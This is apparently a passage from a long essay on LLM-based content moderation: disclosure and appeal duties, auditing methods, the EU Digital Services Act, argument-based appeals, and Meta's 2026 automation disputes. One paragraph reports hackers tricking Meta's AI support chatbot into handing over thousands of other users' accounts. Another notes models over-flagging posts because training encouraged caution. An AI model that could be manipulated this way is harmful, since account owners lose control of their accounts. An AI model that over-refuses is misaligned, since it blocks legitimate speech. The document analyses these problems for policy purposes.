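### An explanation as speech or as a fact

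Suppose the platform had to tell Mara, "A language model removed your post at 14:02 under the rule on threats." This notice would give her facts she can't get from anyone else. Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch treated the Florida and Texas duties as requirements to disclose facts of this kind.

NetChoice and CCIA reply that moderation is not commercial speech, so the advertising standard does not apply and courts should use their strictest test. They call a required explanation compelled speech and liken the duty to explain to Florida's old right of reply, because both burden editorial choices. The Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, argued to the Supreme Court in *NetChoice v. Paxton* that the First Amendment forbids disclosure duties aimed at editorial judgment. The worry is reasonable, because a state that could make Facebook justify every removal might next make a newspaper justify every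 rejected letter.

A notice can report facts, such as which rule the platform applied and whether software applied it. An explanation of why the post falls under the rule is closer to an argument, and somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. In Texas, the attorney general enforces the notice requirements in court, under a law whose sponsor attacked "West Coast oligarchs". An official who shared the sponsor's opinion could challenge the explanations for removals he disliked and ignore the rest. This risk of selective enforcement is probably the best objection to requiring detailed reasons, but it has much less force against a short form with fixed fields, which leaves an official little to dispute.

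The newspaper comparison also fails because a letter writer can open the paper and see what was printed, while Mara has no similar way to detect a demotion. If disclosure is meant to prevent deception, she needs it most for demotion, which the Texas law leaves out.

### Volume, cost and spam

The practical objections concern the third factor in *Mathews*, the cost of further safeguards, though here a company pays rather than the government. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech and almost 9 million of bullying and harassment. Together, that is about 370,000 removals a day.

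Most of that volume needs only an automated notice. If a human reviewer spends three minutes on each appeal, he or she can handle 160 in an eight-hour shift. If 2 percent of the authors appeal, the 7,500 or so daily appeals would require 47 reviewers. If 10 percent appeal, about 235 would be needed. The appeal rates and review time are invented, but a company of Facebook's size could cope even if the real figures were much higher.

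The platforms' strongest example is YouTube, which removes billions of comments a year. At 2 billion removals, the 2 percent assumption means about 685 reviewers would have to be on duty every day. Alito was not persuaded. He wrote that if software flags the comments, it is unclear why disclosing the basis for its decisions would chill YouTube's speech. Language models strengthen his point because they can write a reason with each decision, though a reason that is easy to produce but false does little to help Mara.

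The associations also argue that platforms would moderate less to avoid the trouble of notices and appeals. If a notice costs *n*, a share *a* of authors appeal and each review costs *r*, every removal costs the platform an extra *n* + *a* × *r*. With *n* at a tenth of a cent, *a* at 2 percent and *r* at one dollar, the extra cost is 2.1 cents, and the duty would deter only removals worth less than that to the platform. But if everyone appeals, the cost rises to about a dollar, and the platform has more reason to leave a nasty comment up, which would harm the people it was aimed at. The formula also omits the risk of a lawsuit over a bad explanation.

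The DSA already requires large platforms in Europe to give reasons. Alito suggested that the lower courts look at whether this has chilled the platforms' speech there, and thought it did not appear to have burdened them unduly. He had no measurements, and they would be hard to get because a platform issues no statement of reasons when it decides to leave a post alone. The DSA does show that the companies can build the systems needed to comply. Some in the industry have favored the idea, including Jack Dorsey, who as head of Twitter told a Senate committee in 2020 that all companies should explain their moderation decisions and offer a straightforward appeal.

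The last objection is that giving reasons helps people get around the rules. NetChoice told the Supreme Court that disclosing how its members moderate would embolden "malicious actors". Suppose a spammer's advert contains eight phrases, one of which triggers removal. If the notice names the phrase, the spammer knows immediately what to change. Without that detail, the spammer can still find the phrase in three rounds by testing half of the remaining phrases each time. But probing is harder when a model judges the whole message, and the platform may close an account after each failure, so a detailed notice is still of some use to a spammer.

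Notice is more useful to Mara than to a spammer, because she has one account and will not run experiments that could each earn her a strike. The objection that notice helps spammers is stronger for demotion than for removal. A spammer whose post is removed already knows that the filter caught it, but without notice might have to work out a demotion from falling traffic.

Lawmakers can deal with much of this by exempting spam, as the DSA does for deceptive bulk commercial content. But the platform decides who is a spammer. If Mara pastes her warning into five local groups, a filter may label it spam, and she would lose the post without getting a notice. A real spammer would learn almost nothing new from a one-line notice that names the spam rule, but Mara would have something to dispute.

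## The view that the whole system should be inspected, not each decision

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks that most arguments about moderation start too late, with a post like Mara's that a platform has already judged. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) describes how most lawmakers picture moderation: a policy team writes rules like a legislature, moderators apply them post by post, and an author who disagrees appeals up a hierarchy, as in the courts. Lawmakers who start from that picture give authors more and more rights of appeal. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre" and wants regulators to examine what platforms decide before anyone posts, such as how their software works and which mistakes to tolerate.

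### What appeals miss

Most removals are never reviewed. Facebook removed 933 million pieces of content in 2021, according to Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), Cory Doctorow's summary of Douek's draft. If users had appealed 2 percent of these removals, more than 900 million would still have gone unexamined.

Sometimes a reviewer can't tell whether a removal was right by looking only at the post. Platforms often act against networks of fake accounts because of how the accounts behave together. Douek told Hendrix (2022), in *The Sunday Show*, that Russian accounts in the 2016 US election had shared things as harmless as Bernie Sanders coloring books. A reviewer who saw only such a post would probably restore it.

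Appeals also come from an unrepresentative group. Douek cited Oversight Board figures in which people appealed the removal of their own content 20 times as often as they asked for someone else's content to be removed. The gap arises because authors care more about their own posts and, as Douek pointed out, doesn't mean that Facebook is 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. The ratio describes only the few people who take a case as far as the Board, so it may not hold for ordinary appeals, but the incentive is the same.

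Even a successful appeal may leave the cause of the mistake in place. Early in the pandemic Facebook banned adverts for masks, and its enforcement also removed posts by volunteers who were making them. A volunteer who appealed could get her post back, but the same setting would go on removing other volunteers' posts. Ari Waldman, reviewing Douek's draft for Jotwell in 2022, wrote that case-by-case review leaves "the problems of training and institutional design untouched".

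Douek's remedies therefore apply to the company. It would publish an annual plan explaining its rules, how it will enforce them and what could go wrong. The staff who enforce the rules would be kept separate from those responsible for growth and lobbying. The company would also keep data about its decisions and disclose where its errors cluster. The reasoning comes from Douek's earlier article, *Governing Online Speech* (2021), which argues that because moderation will always involve mistakes, people should ask which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error they prefer.

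Douek accepts that the US government could not constitutionally choose a platform's error rate. At most, it could require the platform to disclose the rate it chose, and the companies that call their feeds editorial speech would probably contest that too.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that a language model's moderation is legitimate only if the platform can justify its power over speech and users can accept it. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the obvious thing for an inspector to measure, but Huang argues that it is not enough to make moderation legitimate.

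Even a system that is right 99.99 percent of the time would worry Huang if its few errors fell mostly on LGBTQ people or racial minorities.

Some posts also have no agreed right answer. In the 20 years to June 2024, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases, and at least one justice dissented in 26. Huang calls a post hard when its context is unclear, the rule is vague, two rules conflict, or following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose. In "William is such a Cheesehead", for example, an American may see a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may recall a slur from the Second World War.

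Huang would judge the handling of easy posts by accuracy, speed and openness. For hard posts, Huang gives more weight to good reasons and the author's participation, including the chance to comment and appeal. Mara's post is probably a hard one, because it doesn't include the voicemail that would settle the matter. So Huang shares Douek's interest in the whole system but would still give Mara a hearing.

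This compromise is attractive if the platform can tell which posts are hard. Huang suggests looking for cases where the model is uncertain or disagrees with a human moderator. But the general-purpose models in Hu's main test were all overconfident, so a platform that relied on the model's confidence would classify some hard posts as easy. An inspector therefore has to check the posts classified as easy too.

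### How an inspection would work

An inspection can begin with a random sample of verdicts. Suppose a model judges a million posts, removes 10,000 and leaves 990,000 up. An auditor draws 500 posts at random from each group and gives them to human reviewers, who find that 100 of the removals were wrong and that 5 of the posts left up should have come down. Across all million posts, those rates suggest about 2,000 wrong removals and 9,900 missed violations. The second estimate is very rough because it depends on five posts, but appeals by authors would have revealed none of those violations.

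The reviewers should not see the model's verdict, because automation bias may lead them to agree with it. The auditor should also mix the two groups of posts, so that the reviewers cannot guess the verdict from the group a post came in.

Reviewers who see only what was in the prompt can audit the model's judgment. To audit the whole system, they also need the thread, in which the neighbour confirms the voicemail. Running the audit both ways shows how many errors come from missing context.

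Two or more people should judge each post, because reviewers make mistakes and disagree. Huang notes that Facebook used a separate panel of three reviewers to check its first-line moderators. Raw agreement can be misleading when most posts are harmless. If two reviewers each pass 90 percent of posts at random, they will agree on 82 percent of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

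κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the reviewers agree on 90 percent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is only moderate. The auditor should report posts on which reviewers still disagree as a separate group, instead of counting them as the model's errors.

A random sample may show that a model removes more posts in one dialect, but not why, since the speakers may also write about different things. A paired test gets closer to the cause. The auditor takes a text, changes one feature, such as the dialect or the name of the person mentioned, and gives both versions to the model. Only the pairs with different verdicts matter. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs the model flags only the dialect version 50 times and only the standard version 10 times. If dialect made no difference, those 60 pairs should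 split roughly 30 to 30, so a split of 50 to 10 is strong evidence of bias. (Small biases need many more pairs.)

The auditor should check that the versions being compared mean the same thing and whether the model's decisions flip by chance, as Weng and colleagues did with their reworded policies. For a model that ranks posts, the auditor can put each version into the same list and compare their positions.

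Neither test is much use if nobody knows which system produced the verdicts. So besides the audit trail for each decision that Citron proposed, the platform needs a dated record of every change to the system. Before a change goes live, engineers can run last month's posts through the new version and check which verdicts change. If something goes wrong anyway, the platform can use the record to find whom it affected. For example, if an employee deletes the exception for reported threats on Monday and someone restores it on Thursday, the platform can find every post that the model removed as a threat in between.

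The platform should publish its error rates by language and topic. If it makes 10,000 errors in a million posts, its overall error rate is 1 percent. But if 10,000 of those posts are in a minority language and 3,000 of the errors fall on them, the error rate in that language is 30 percent, while the rate for all other posts is about 0.7 percent. The platform should also report wrong removals separately from missed violations, since a combined error rate could fall just because the model had stopped removing anything.

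A platform that knows which posts the auditor will check could use a better model for those, so auditors should draw their samples from live records, preferably without warning.

### The European version

The DSA makes part of this compulsory for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, such as free expression and non-discrimination. The companies must consider how their moderation and recommendation systems contribute to these risks, and keep the supporting documents for three years. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing or testing an algorithm.

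Article 40 lets regulators ask a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and detailed rules for those requests took effect in October 2025. The article also gives qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on the platform.

In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of companies (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It added ChatGPT as a search engine because the law has no category for very large AI services, according to notes by Bruns (2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*) on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

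Researcher access was among the first DSA duties the Commission enforced. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access, in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA.

In 2026 the Commission turned to the design of the feed. Euronews published *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) on November 6, and the European Commission's digest for that month (2026) included a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA, apparently in the same case. An appeal over a single post could not have led to such an order, but the order concerns the feed's effect on viewers. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an explainer from the Center for Countering Digital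 Hate, also concentrates on children's safety and addictive design. Article 34 also covers wrongful removal, as a matter of free expression, but that does not seem to have been the Commission's priority.

Another weakness is that the companies write their own risk assessments. Outside auditors then examine their safeguards, and both sets of reports become public. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their outlet built a searchable library where people could ask an AI assistant about the reports. According to Bruns's notes, researcher access is helpful but imperfect, and it is still somewhat unclear whether the regulations have had good results.

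The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy for each official EU language. But if a company calculates those indicators from successful appeals, they will have the gaps that Douek describes.

### The Oversight Board's research

The Oversight Board began by ruling on single posts but is now studying a whole system. When Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced models in moderation, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They called for independent oversight whether people or machines do the moderating, and for regular audits of actual performance. They also urged Meta to publish the results of its tests across different cultures and conflict zones, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail).

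On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board announced research that will lead to industry-wide guidance. It asked the public about appeals and escalation, how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, and how to use context without introducing bias or invented facts. It also asked about languages with little training data, about images, audio and video, and about ways to test and audit the systems. The Board does not seem to have published the report by early December.

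The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. That should let it examine things outside researchers can't, but readers will have trouble checking its conclusions if the evidence stays secret. Meta also created the Board and funds it through a trust, which is another reason to want published test results.

An auditor could miss hate speech that is written in code. In a response to the Board, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust and used a juice box emoji to stand for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". If a model left such a post up, blind reviewers who don't know the code might pass it too, and the audit would count the model's mistake as a correct decision. CyberWell also says that platforms enforce their rules unevenly against accounts with large followings. Auditors could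 check this with a paired test, attaching the same post to a small account and a large one.

### An audit restores nobody's post

The obvious objection is that Mara still doesn't have her post back. An audit may show that 20 percent of removals under the rule on threats are wrong, but she won't learn whether hers is one of them unless it was in the sample. She also has no chance to produce the voicemail.

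In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to Douek, the legal scholar Kate Klonick agrees that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. But she argues that they are part of the system, and that setting them against systemic reform could undo protections that advocates fought hard to win. She also doubts that more disclosure would end accountability theatre, citing Ethan Bernstein's research on factories, where closer observation can lead workers to hide what they do. And she strongly objects to giving a government agency power over the "quality" of moderation when nobody has defined quality.

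Some evidence suggests that single cases can change a system. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75 percent of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. The figure is the Board's own and counts small and large changes equally, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that appeals do not affect how a system is designed.

One of Douek's own proposals, "aggregated claims", would join the two approaches. A reviewer would examine every adverse decision made under one rule over a given period, looking for a shared cause. Suppose Mara and 39 others appeal in the same week on the grounds that they were reporting threats. The platform checks its records, finds that the prompt had lost the exception, and reviews all 2,000 removals made under the faulty version. If 600 were wrong, it can restore them all, including at least 560 whose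 authors never appealed.

This works only if somebody compares the appeals and the platform kept its records. Making Mara wait for 39 other people would also be unfair, so the platform should decide her appeal at once and pass the details to the auditors. Pooled appeals can't replace the random sample, because a tenant may never file anything when her landlord threatens her in a coded post that stays up.

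## The view that models can hear most appeals, and Meta's record in 2026

An audit can measure how often a platform misjudges posts like Mara's, but a person or a model still has to decide her appeal. Supporters of automated appeals would use a second language model. Mara could submit the voicemail at ten in the evening and have an answer that night.

### The case for automated appeals

Speed is the most obvious advantage, since a post that returns after nine days has lost most of its readers.

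Human review of posts also costs money, so platforms have to ration it. A model cheap enough to recheck every removal would help even authors who never appeal.

Models can also read more languages than any team of moderators. Meta (2026) announced in March that its newer AI enforcement systems work in the languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. A platform that relies on people has to hire moderators for each language, and it may have nobody on duty who can read a post in a language with few speakers.

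Few supporters would drop human reviewers altogether. Meta plans to keep people for "the highest risk and most critical decisions", such as appeals against disabled accounts. Software would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, which is hard on the people who do it now. Kath and colleagues describe a more cautious arrangement, in which the model summarises long threads or video transcripts and drafts the explanation to support the human reviewer's judgment, not replace it.

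Wisniak objected that an automated appeal against an automated decision can become a self-perpetuating loop. That depends on whether the author's reply can change the result and whether the second model makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Appeals built from arguments

A language model that rejects Mara's appeal can give her a paragraph of reasons, but nothing guarantees that refuting the paragraph would change the verdict. Some researchers have built systems in which it would. They work in four steps:

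1. A language model lists arguments for and against a decision, such as removing Mara's post.
2. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for how strong it is on its own.
3. A fixed formula combines the scores into one score for the decision. No language model is involved in this step.
4. Someone who disagrees attacks an argument or adds a new one, and the formula runs again.

Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use a formula called DF-QuAD. It first combines the arguments on each side. Two arguments with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 give 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9, so a second argument adds something but the total never passes 1. Let *f* be the combined strength for the decision, *a* the combined strength against it and *b* the decision's own base score. Then

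score = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*f* − *a*) if *f* is at least as large as *a*

score = *b* − *b* × (*a* − *f*) if *a* is larger

The same formula applies to each argument that has its own replies. Suppose Mara's platform starts from *b* = 0.5 and removes a post when the score is above 0.5. Mara attacks the argument that her post contains a threat of arson. She replies that her landlord made the threat, and attaches the recording. The model scores her reply at 0.9, which cuts the argument's strength from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08.

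| | Before Mara's reply | After it |
|---|---|---|
| For removal: the post contains a threat of arson | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| For removal: it concerns an identifiable person | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Against removal: the threat is in quotation marks | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Combined strength for removal | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Final score for removal | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Her post goes back up, and she can see which argument made the difference. But a language model chose the 0.9. If it had scored her reply at 0.7, the final score would have been 0.51 and the post would have stayed down. Dejl and colleagues call this kind of explanation faithful, and it does show accurately how the scores were combined. But it doesn't explain why a recording is worth 0.9 rather than 0.7, which is the whole dispute in a close case.

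Their system, ArgEval, also lets users change the scores directly. That makes sense for a doctor using it as an adviser. On a social platform, spammers would set the scores of the arguments against them to zero, so a post's author could add arguments, but someone else would have to score them.

Earlier systems of this kind generate new arguments for each case, so if Mara wins, the next tenant who quotes a threat has to win separately. Dejl and colleagues call this local contestability. They designed ArgEval to offer global contestability, where a correction in one case also improves later decisions.

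ArgEval does this by preparing most of the arguments in advance. A language model reads the written guidelines and produces a general set of arguments, each with a condition for when it applies. When a case arrives, the model only extracts the relevant facts. Software then drops the arguments whose conditions are not met and applies the formula to those that remain. If the general set on Mara's platform had no argument about quoted threats, her appeal could add one, which would then apply to everyone who quotes a threat.

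The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, not on moderation. They created 360 patient descriptions by varying five features, such as age and the tumour's location, and had the system score nine treatments for each patient. An oncologist helped them write the rules that determined the right answers.

They then corrected the system's output for one patient, for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too high. They adjusted the scores of some arguments about one dose of radiotherapy and clarified the definitions of two facts, because the model had failed to infer that the reasons against surgery applied to a tumour in the thalamus. Across all the patients, the share of scores that matched the right answers rose from 0.80 to 0.88.

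That is a large gain from one case, and probably more than a platform should expect. The researchers deliberately picked a version with moderate results, and the patients differed in only five features, so one correction affected many of them. Posts vary far more. The corrected system also only matched the same language model prompted with just the guidelines and a request for a score, though ArgEval used far less computation and people could correct it.

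Global contestability can spread mistakes as well. If a man who threatens his neighbours wins an appeal by falsely claiming that he was quoting someone, and his argument goes into the general set, later threats in quotation marks may stay up too. A platform could reduce this risk by letting an appeal change the author's own case at once, while its staff test any general change on past posts before adopting it.

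### Two judges with the same blind spots

Suppose a model wrongly removes 100 posts and all 100 authors appeal. If the reviewer repeats 80 percent of the first model's errors, it restores 20 posts. An independent reviewer that is wrong 10 percent of the time restores 90. If some authors don't appeal, both numbers are lower.

In the earlier calculation, a review is worth *p* × *v* × *L*, where *v* is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects. With *L* = 10 and 30 percent of appeals justified, a human reviewer who costs 2 and corrects 90 percent of errors produces a net gain of 0.7 per appeal. A model that costs 0.2 but corrects only 20 percent produces 0.4, while one that costs the same and corrects 90 percent produces 2.5. So supporters of automated appeals are right about the economics if the second judge is independent. Otherwise, even a tenfold saving doesn't make up for the errors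 it leaves in place.

Accuracy scores don't show whether two models' errors are independent. If two models each misjudge 5 percent of posts and their errors are unrelated, both misjudge the same post only 0.25 percent of the time. If their errors are identical, that figure is 5 percent, and an appeal from one model to the other corrects nothing.

Using a model from another company may help, but models trained in similar ways can share a bias. Kath and colleagues cite research on older models in which LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, from different companies, both flagged too many posts as abusive. The bias was in the same direction across several datasets and prompts, and the researchers attributed it to training that encouraged caution.

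A model can usefully review its own verdict when it is given new evidence. If the first verdict was wrong because the model didn't have the voicemail, adding it to the prompt may be enough. But if the model misread the exception for reported threats, it will probably misread it again. Human reviewers are not automatically independent either, especially if they read the model's reasons before they read the post.

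A platform can measure how often its appeals model would repeat the original mistakes. It can give the model 1,000 removals that a panel of people has judged wrong, withhold the first verdict, and count how many the model upholds. If it upholds 800, appeals to it would leave most wrongful removals in place. The test should also include removals that the panel judged correct, since a model that restored everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

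### What Meta announced and what its figures cover

Meta is the largest test of this view so far. In its March announcement, Meta said that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors and deploy more advanced AI systems once they consistently outperformed its current methods. It also extended an AI support assistant to many more countries. The assistant can show people why Meta took down their content and what their appeal options are. It typically responds in under five seconds, though that is the time it takes to answer a question, not necessarily to decide an appeal.

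By June, about half of Meta's review requests were going to large language models instead of people, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026, for Fortune). The goal was 90 percent or more for some categories of violation by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives 90 percent as the target for content review in general, but Wallace's narrower version is probably more exact. Neither article separates appeals from other reviews, so the share of appeals that a model decides could be well above or well below half.

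Meta says its models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. If so, that is a good reason to use them for first decisions. The Bluesky test supports only the claim about violations, because the models in that test also wrongly flagged more posts.

The 13 percent is a relative figure, and Meta's public statements don't include the underlying error rate. Mistakes could have fallen from 100 per thousand decisions to 87, or from 10 to 8.7. Results probably also vary a good deal by category. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught twice as much violating content as Meta's review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

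The figure can't show whether models are good at appeals, because an appeals judge has to be right about the cases the first judge got wrong. Suppose human moderators wrongly remove 100 posts where models would remove 87, and every author appeals. If an appeals model repeats 80 percent of the models' errors, about 70 of the 87 posts stay down. If independent human reviewers correct 90 percent of the moderators' errors, 10 of the 100 stay down. In this example, the automated system makes 13 percent fewer mistakes at first but leaves seven times as many uncorrected. Meta could answer the question by publishing how often its appeals models uphold removals that a panel of people considers wrong.

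### Users who could not reach a person

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. One night in March, Meta told her it had flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed. A week later, an automated reply rejected the appeal and added, "You cannot request another review of this decision" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*).

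A user can lose about as much here as in any moderation decision. In its announcement that month, Meta promised that people would have "a key role" in this kind of appeal. That phrase could describe a system in which a person reads only some of the appeals.

More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The petition shows that many people wanted human review, but not how many bans were wrong, since people whom Meta rightly banned could sign it too.

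Meta's spokesman replied that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new models. But the reply was about the bans, not the appeals, and Constantin does not identify the kind of software that handled Hanson's appeal. A better model for first decisions would not have helped someone whom an older tool had already banned and who couldn't get anyone to review the ban.

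Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost the accounts of JuneteenthNY, a group she had run for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. A reviewer, human or model, who looked only at the accounts' posts might have upheld the ban, because the evidence in Rodney's favor would have been in the login records.

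Giving a model the power to fix such things is also risky. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that AI helped raise the success rate for recovering hacked accounts by more than 30 percent in the United States and Canada. In May 2026, however, hackers tricked Meta's AI support chatbot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts, about 20,000 of them according to Hutchinson and 34,000 according to Constantin. The chatbot was not judging content, but an appeals model has a similar problem because it has to accept new information from people who appeal, some of whom are lying.

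### The No Kings suspension

On October 17, 2026, the American protest movement No Kings held events around the country to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Instagram took the movement's account offline. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account returned after about 90 minutes, but organisers couldn't post until after 5 p.m.

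Just after 6 p.m., Meta's spokesman called the suspension an error and explained that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger automated systems. The next day he said instead that security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's language model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in sudden bursts. Torff (2026) quotes him in *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* as saying that the requests "resembled automated bot traffic".

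A language model was therefore involved, but on the users' side. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) also attributes the suspension to "reading" activity. Nothing in Meta's account suggests that a model judged what No Kings had written. The incident is evidence about automated security systems but only weak evidence about language models that judge content.

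It does show why people need to be given the right reason for a decision before they appeal. An organiser who relied on Meta's first explanation would have argued that a national day of action naturally produces a lot of posts, which would have been true but irrelevant, because the mistake had nothing to do with the posts. An appeals model that read every post on the account would have missed the cause for the same reason.

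### Meta in Brazil's electoral court

Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign took Meta to the Superior Electoral Court on October 10, 2026, fifteen days before his runoff against Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign accused Meta of favoring Bolsonaro through biased algorithms and restrictions on Lula's posts. Its filings also complained of mistranslated comments.

Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave Meta 48 hours to say whether it had limited the distribution of Lula's posts, excluded them from recommendations or blocked them in particular places. Richter (2026), in *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula*, quotes the judge as saying that the alleged events took place in an environment that only Meta controls. The president's campaign had the same difficulty as Mara in finding out what had happened to its posts, but it could get a court to question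 Meta.

On October 15 the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day it didn't. A majority of the judges had backed the order by the next day (Morales, 2026, *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta*). The court then found Meta's first response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove it had not restricted either candidate.

Meta denied treating Brazil's presidential campaigns unequally and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever an automated system restricted a presidential campaign's ad account. EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026) describes this review as court-ordered, though some other reports make it sound voluntary. Meta evidently considered prompt human review possible for a handful of important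 accounts. The measure did not cover ordinary users, or even the campaigns' unpaid posts.

Other evidence made the technical explanation harder to accept. Wallace cites a report in the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo that Meta employees acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced more restrictions than Bolsonaro's. Electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate. But Bolsonaro's campaign joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. A difference between candidates doesn't prove favoritism, since one campaign may have bought more adverts or used phrases that set off a filter. Paired tests, in which the same advert is submitted once for each candidate, could help, but they would need Meta's cooperation or its records.

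Lula won the runoff. On November 10 the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.5 million, for failing to comply with its orders. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições* (Maia, 2026) reports that the judges found Meta had missed deadlines and supplied incomplete information without transparency. *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season* (Lourenço, 2026) reports that the federal police opened an investigation into possible manipulation of platform algorithms the same day.

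Nobody outside Meta can yet say whether a language model restricted any of Lula's posts. Brazil's electoral court had ordered Meta to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate, and prosecutors said the company had not fully complied. Meta has admitted only that technical errors led it to deactivate some of Lula's adverts, according to EconoTimes' *Brazil's Electoral Court Fines Meta $1.3 Million in Election Dispute* (2026).

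### What employees say, and Meta's reply

Meta's own staff have made the most direct criticism of its new systems. By June, some employees had warned that the change was happening too fast and with too little oversight. In November others spoke to the *Guardian*, and Dupré (2026) summarises their account in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts that should stay up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. Users also found mistakes harder to fix, and one employee said that even knowing someone at Meta was often not enough to get help with a complicated case.

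These employees may have exaggerated, since they had watched colleagues lose their jobs to the software they were criticising. They were also describing "AI systems" in general, which may include older tools. But they are better placed than outsiders to know what happens to an appeal. What they say about languages also weakens one of the main arguments for automation, because a model that can process a language may still misjudge its slang.

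Meta rejected claims of political bias, repeated the 13 percent and 10 percent figures, and said people can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. It did not say who or what decides those appeals.

Both sides could be right about accuracy. Suppose 90 percent of posts are easy and 10 percent are hard. If human reviewers misjudge 5 percent of the easy posts and 20 percent of the hard ones, their overall error rate is 6.5 percent. If models misjudge 3.5 percent of the easy posts and 25 percent of the hard ones, their overall rate is 5.65 percent. The models then make 13 percent fewer mistakes overall, as Meta says, but a quarter more on hard posts. Employees call these hard posts nuanced, and they probably make up a large share of the posts that authors appeal.

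## Which acts European law lets an author contest

In the European Union, Meta can't leave appeals to a model alone, because the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise them. But this helps Mara only if she can appeal against what the platform did to her post, and the law probably doesn't cover some common platform actions.

Suppose Alder Street is in Dublin. A language model wrongly attributes the landlord's threat to Mara, so the platform applies its rule on threats and ranks her post lower in the local feed.

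### What the platform must tell her

Article 17 of the DSA requires any service that stores users' content to send a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts that content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) lists the four kinds of restriction covered: limits on visibility, on payments, on use of the service and on the account. The European Commission had proposed covering only removal and blocking, but Parliament and the member states widened the list, which now names demotion, so Mara should get a statement. The text of the law, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the service to send it by the day the restriction starts.

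An adequate notice to Mara might look like this:

| What Article 17 requires | What the notice could say |
|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies | "We have lowered your post in the feed in all countries for 30 days." |
| The facts behind the decision, including whether somebody reported the post | "Our own checks found the words 'I'll burn you out'. Nobody reported the post." |
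| Any use of automated means | "A language model found the post and judged it." |
| The rule, and why the post breaks it | "We do not allow threats of violence. We read these words as your threat to a neighbour." |
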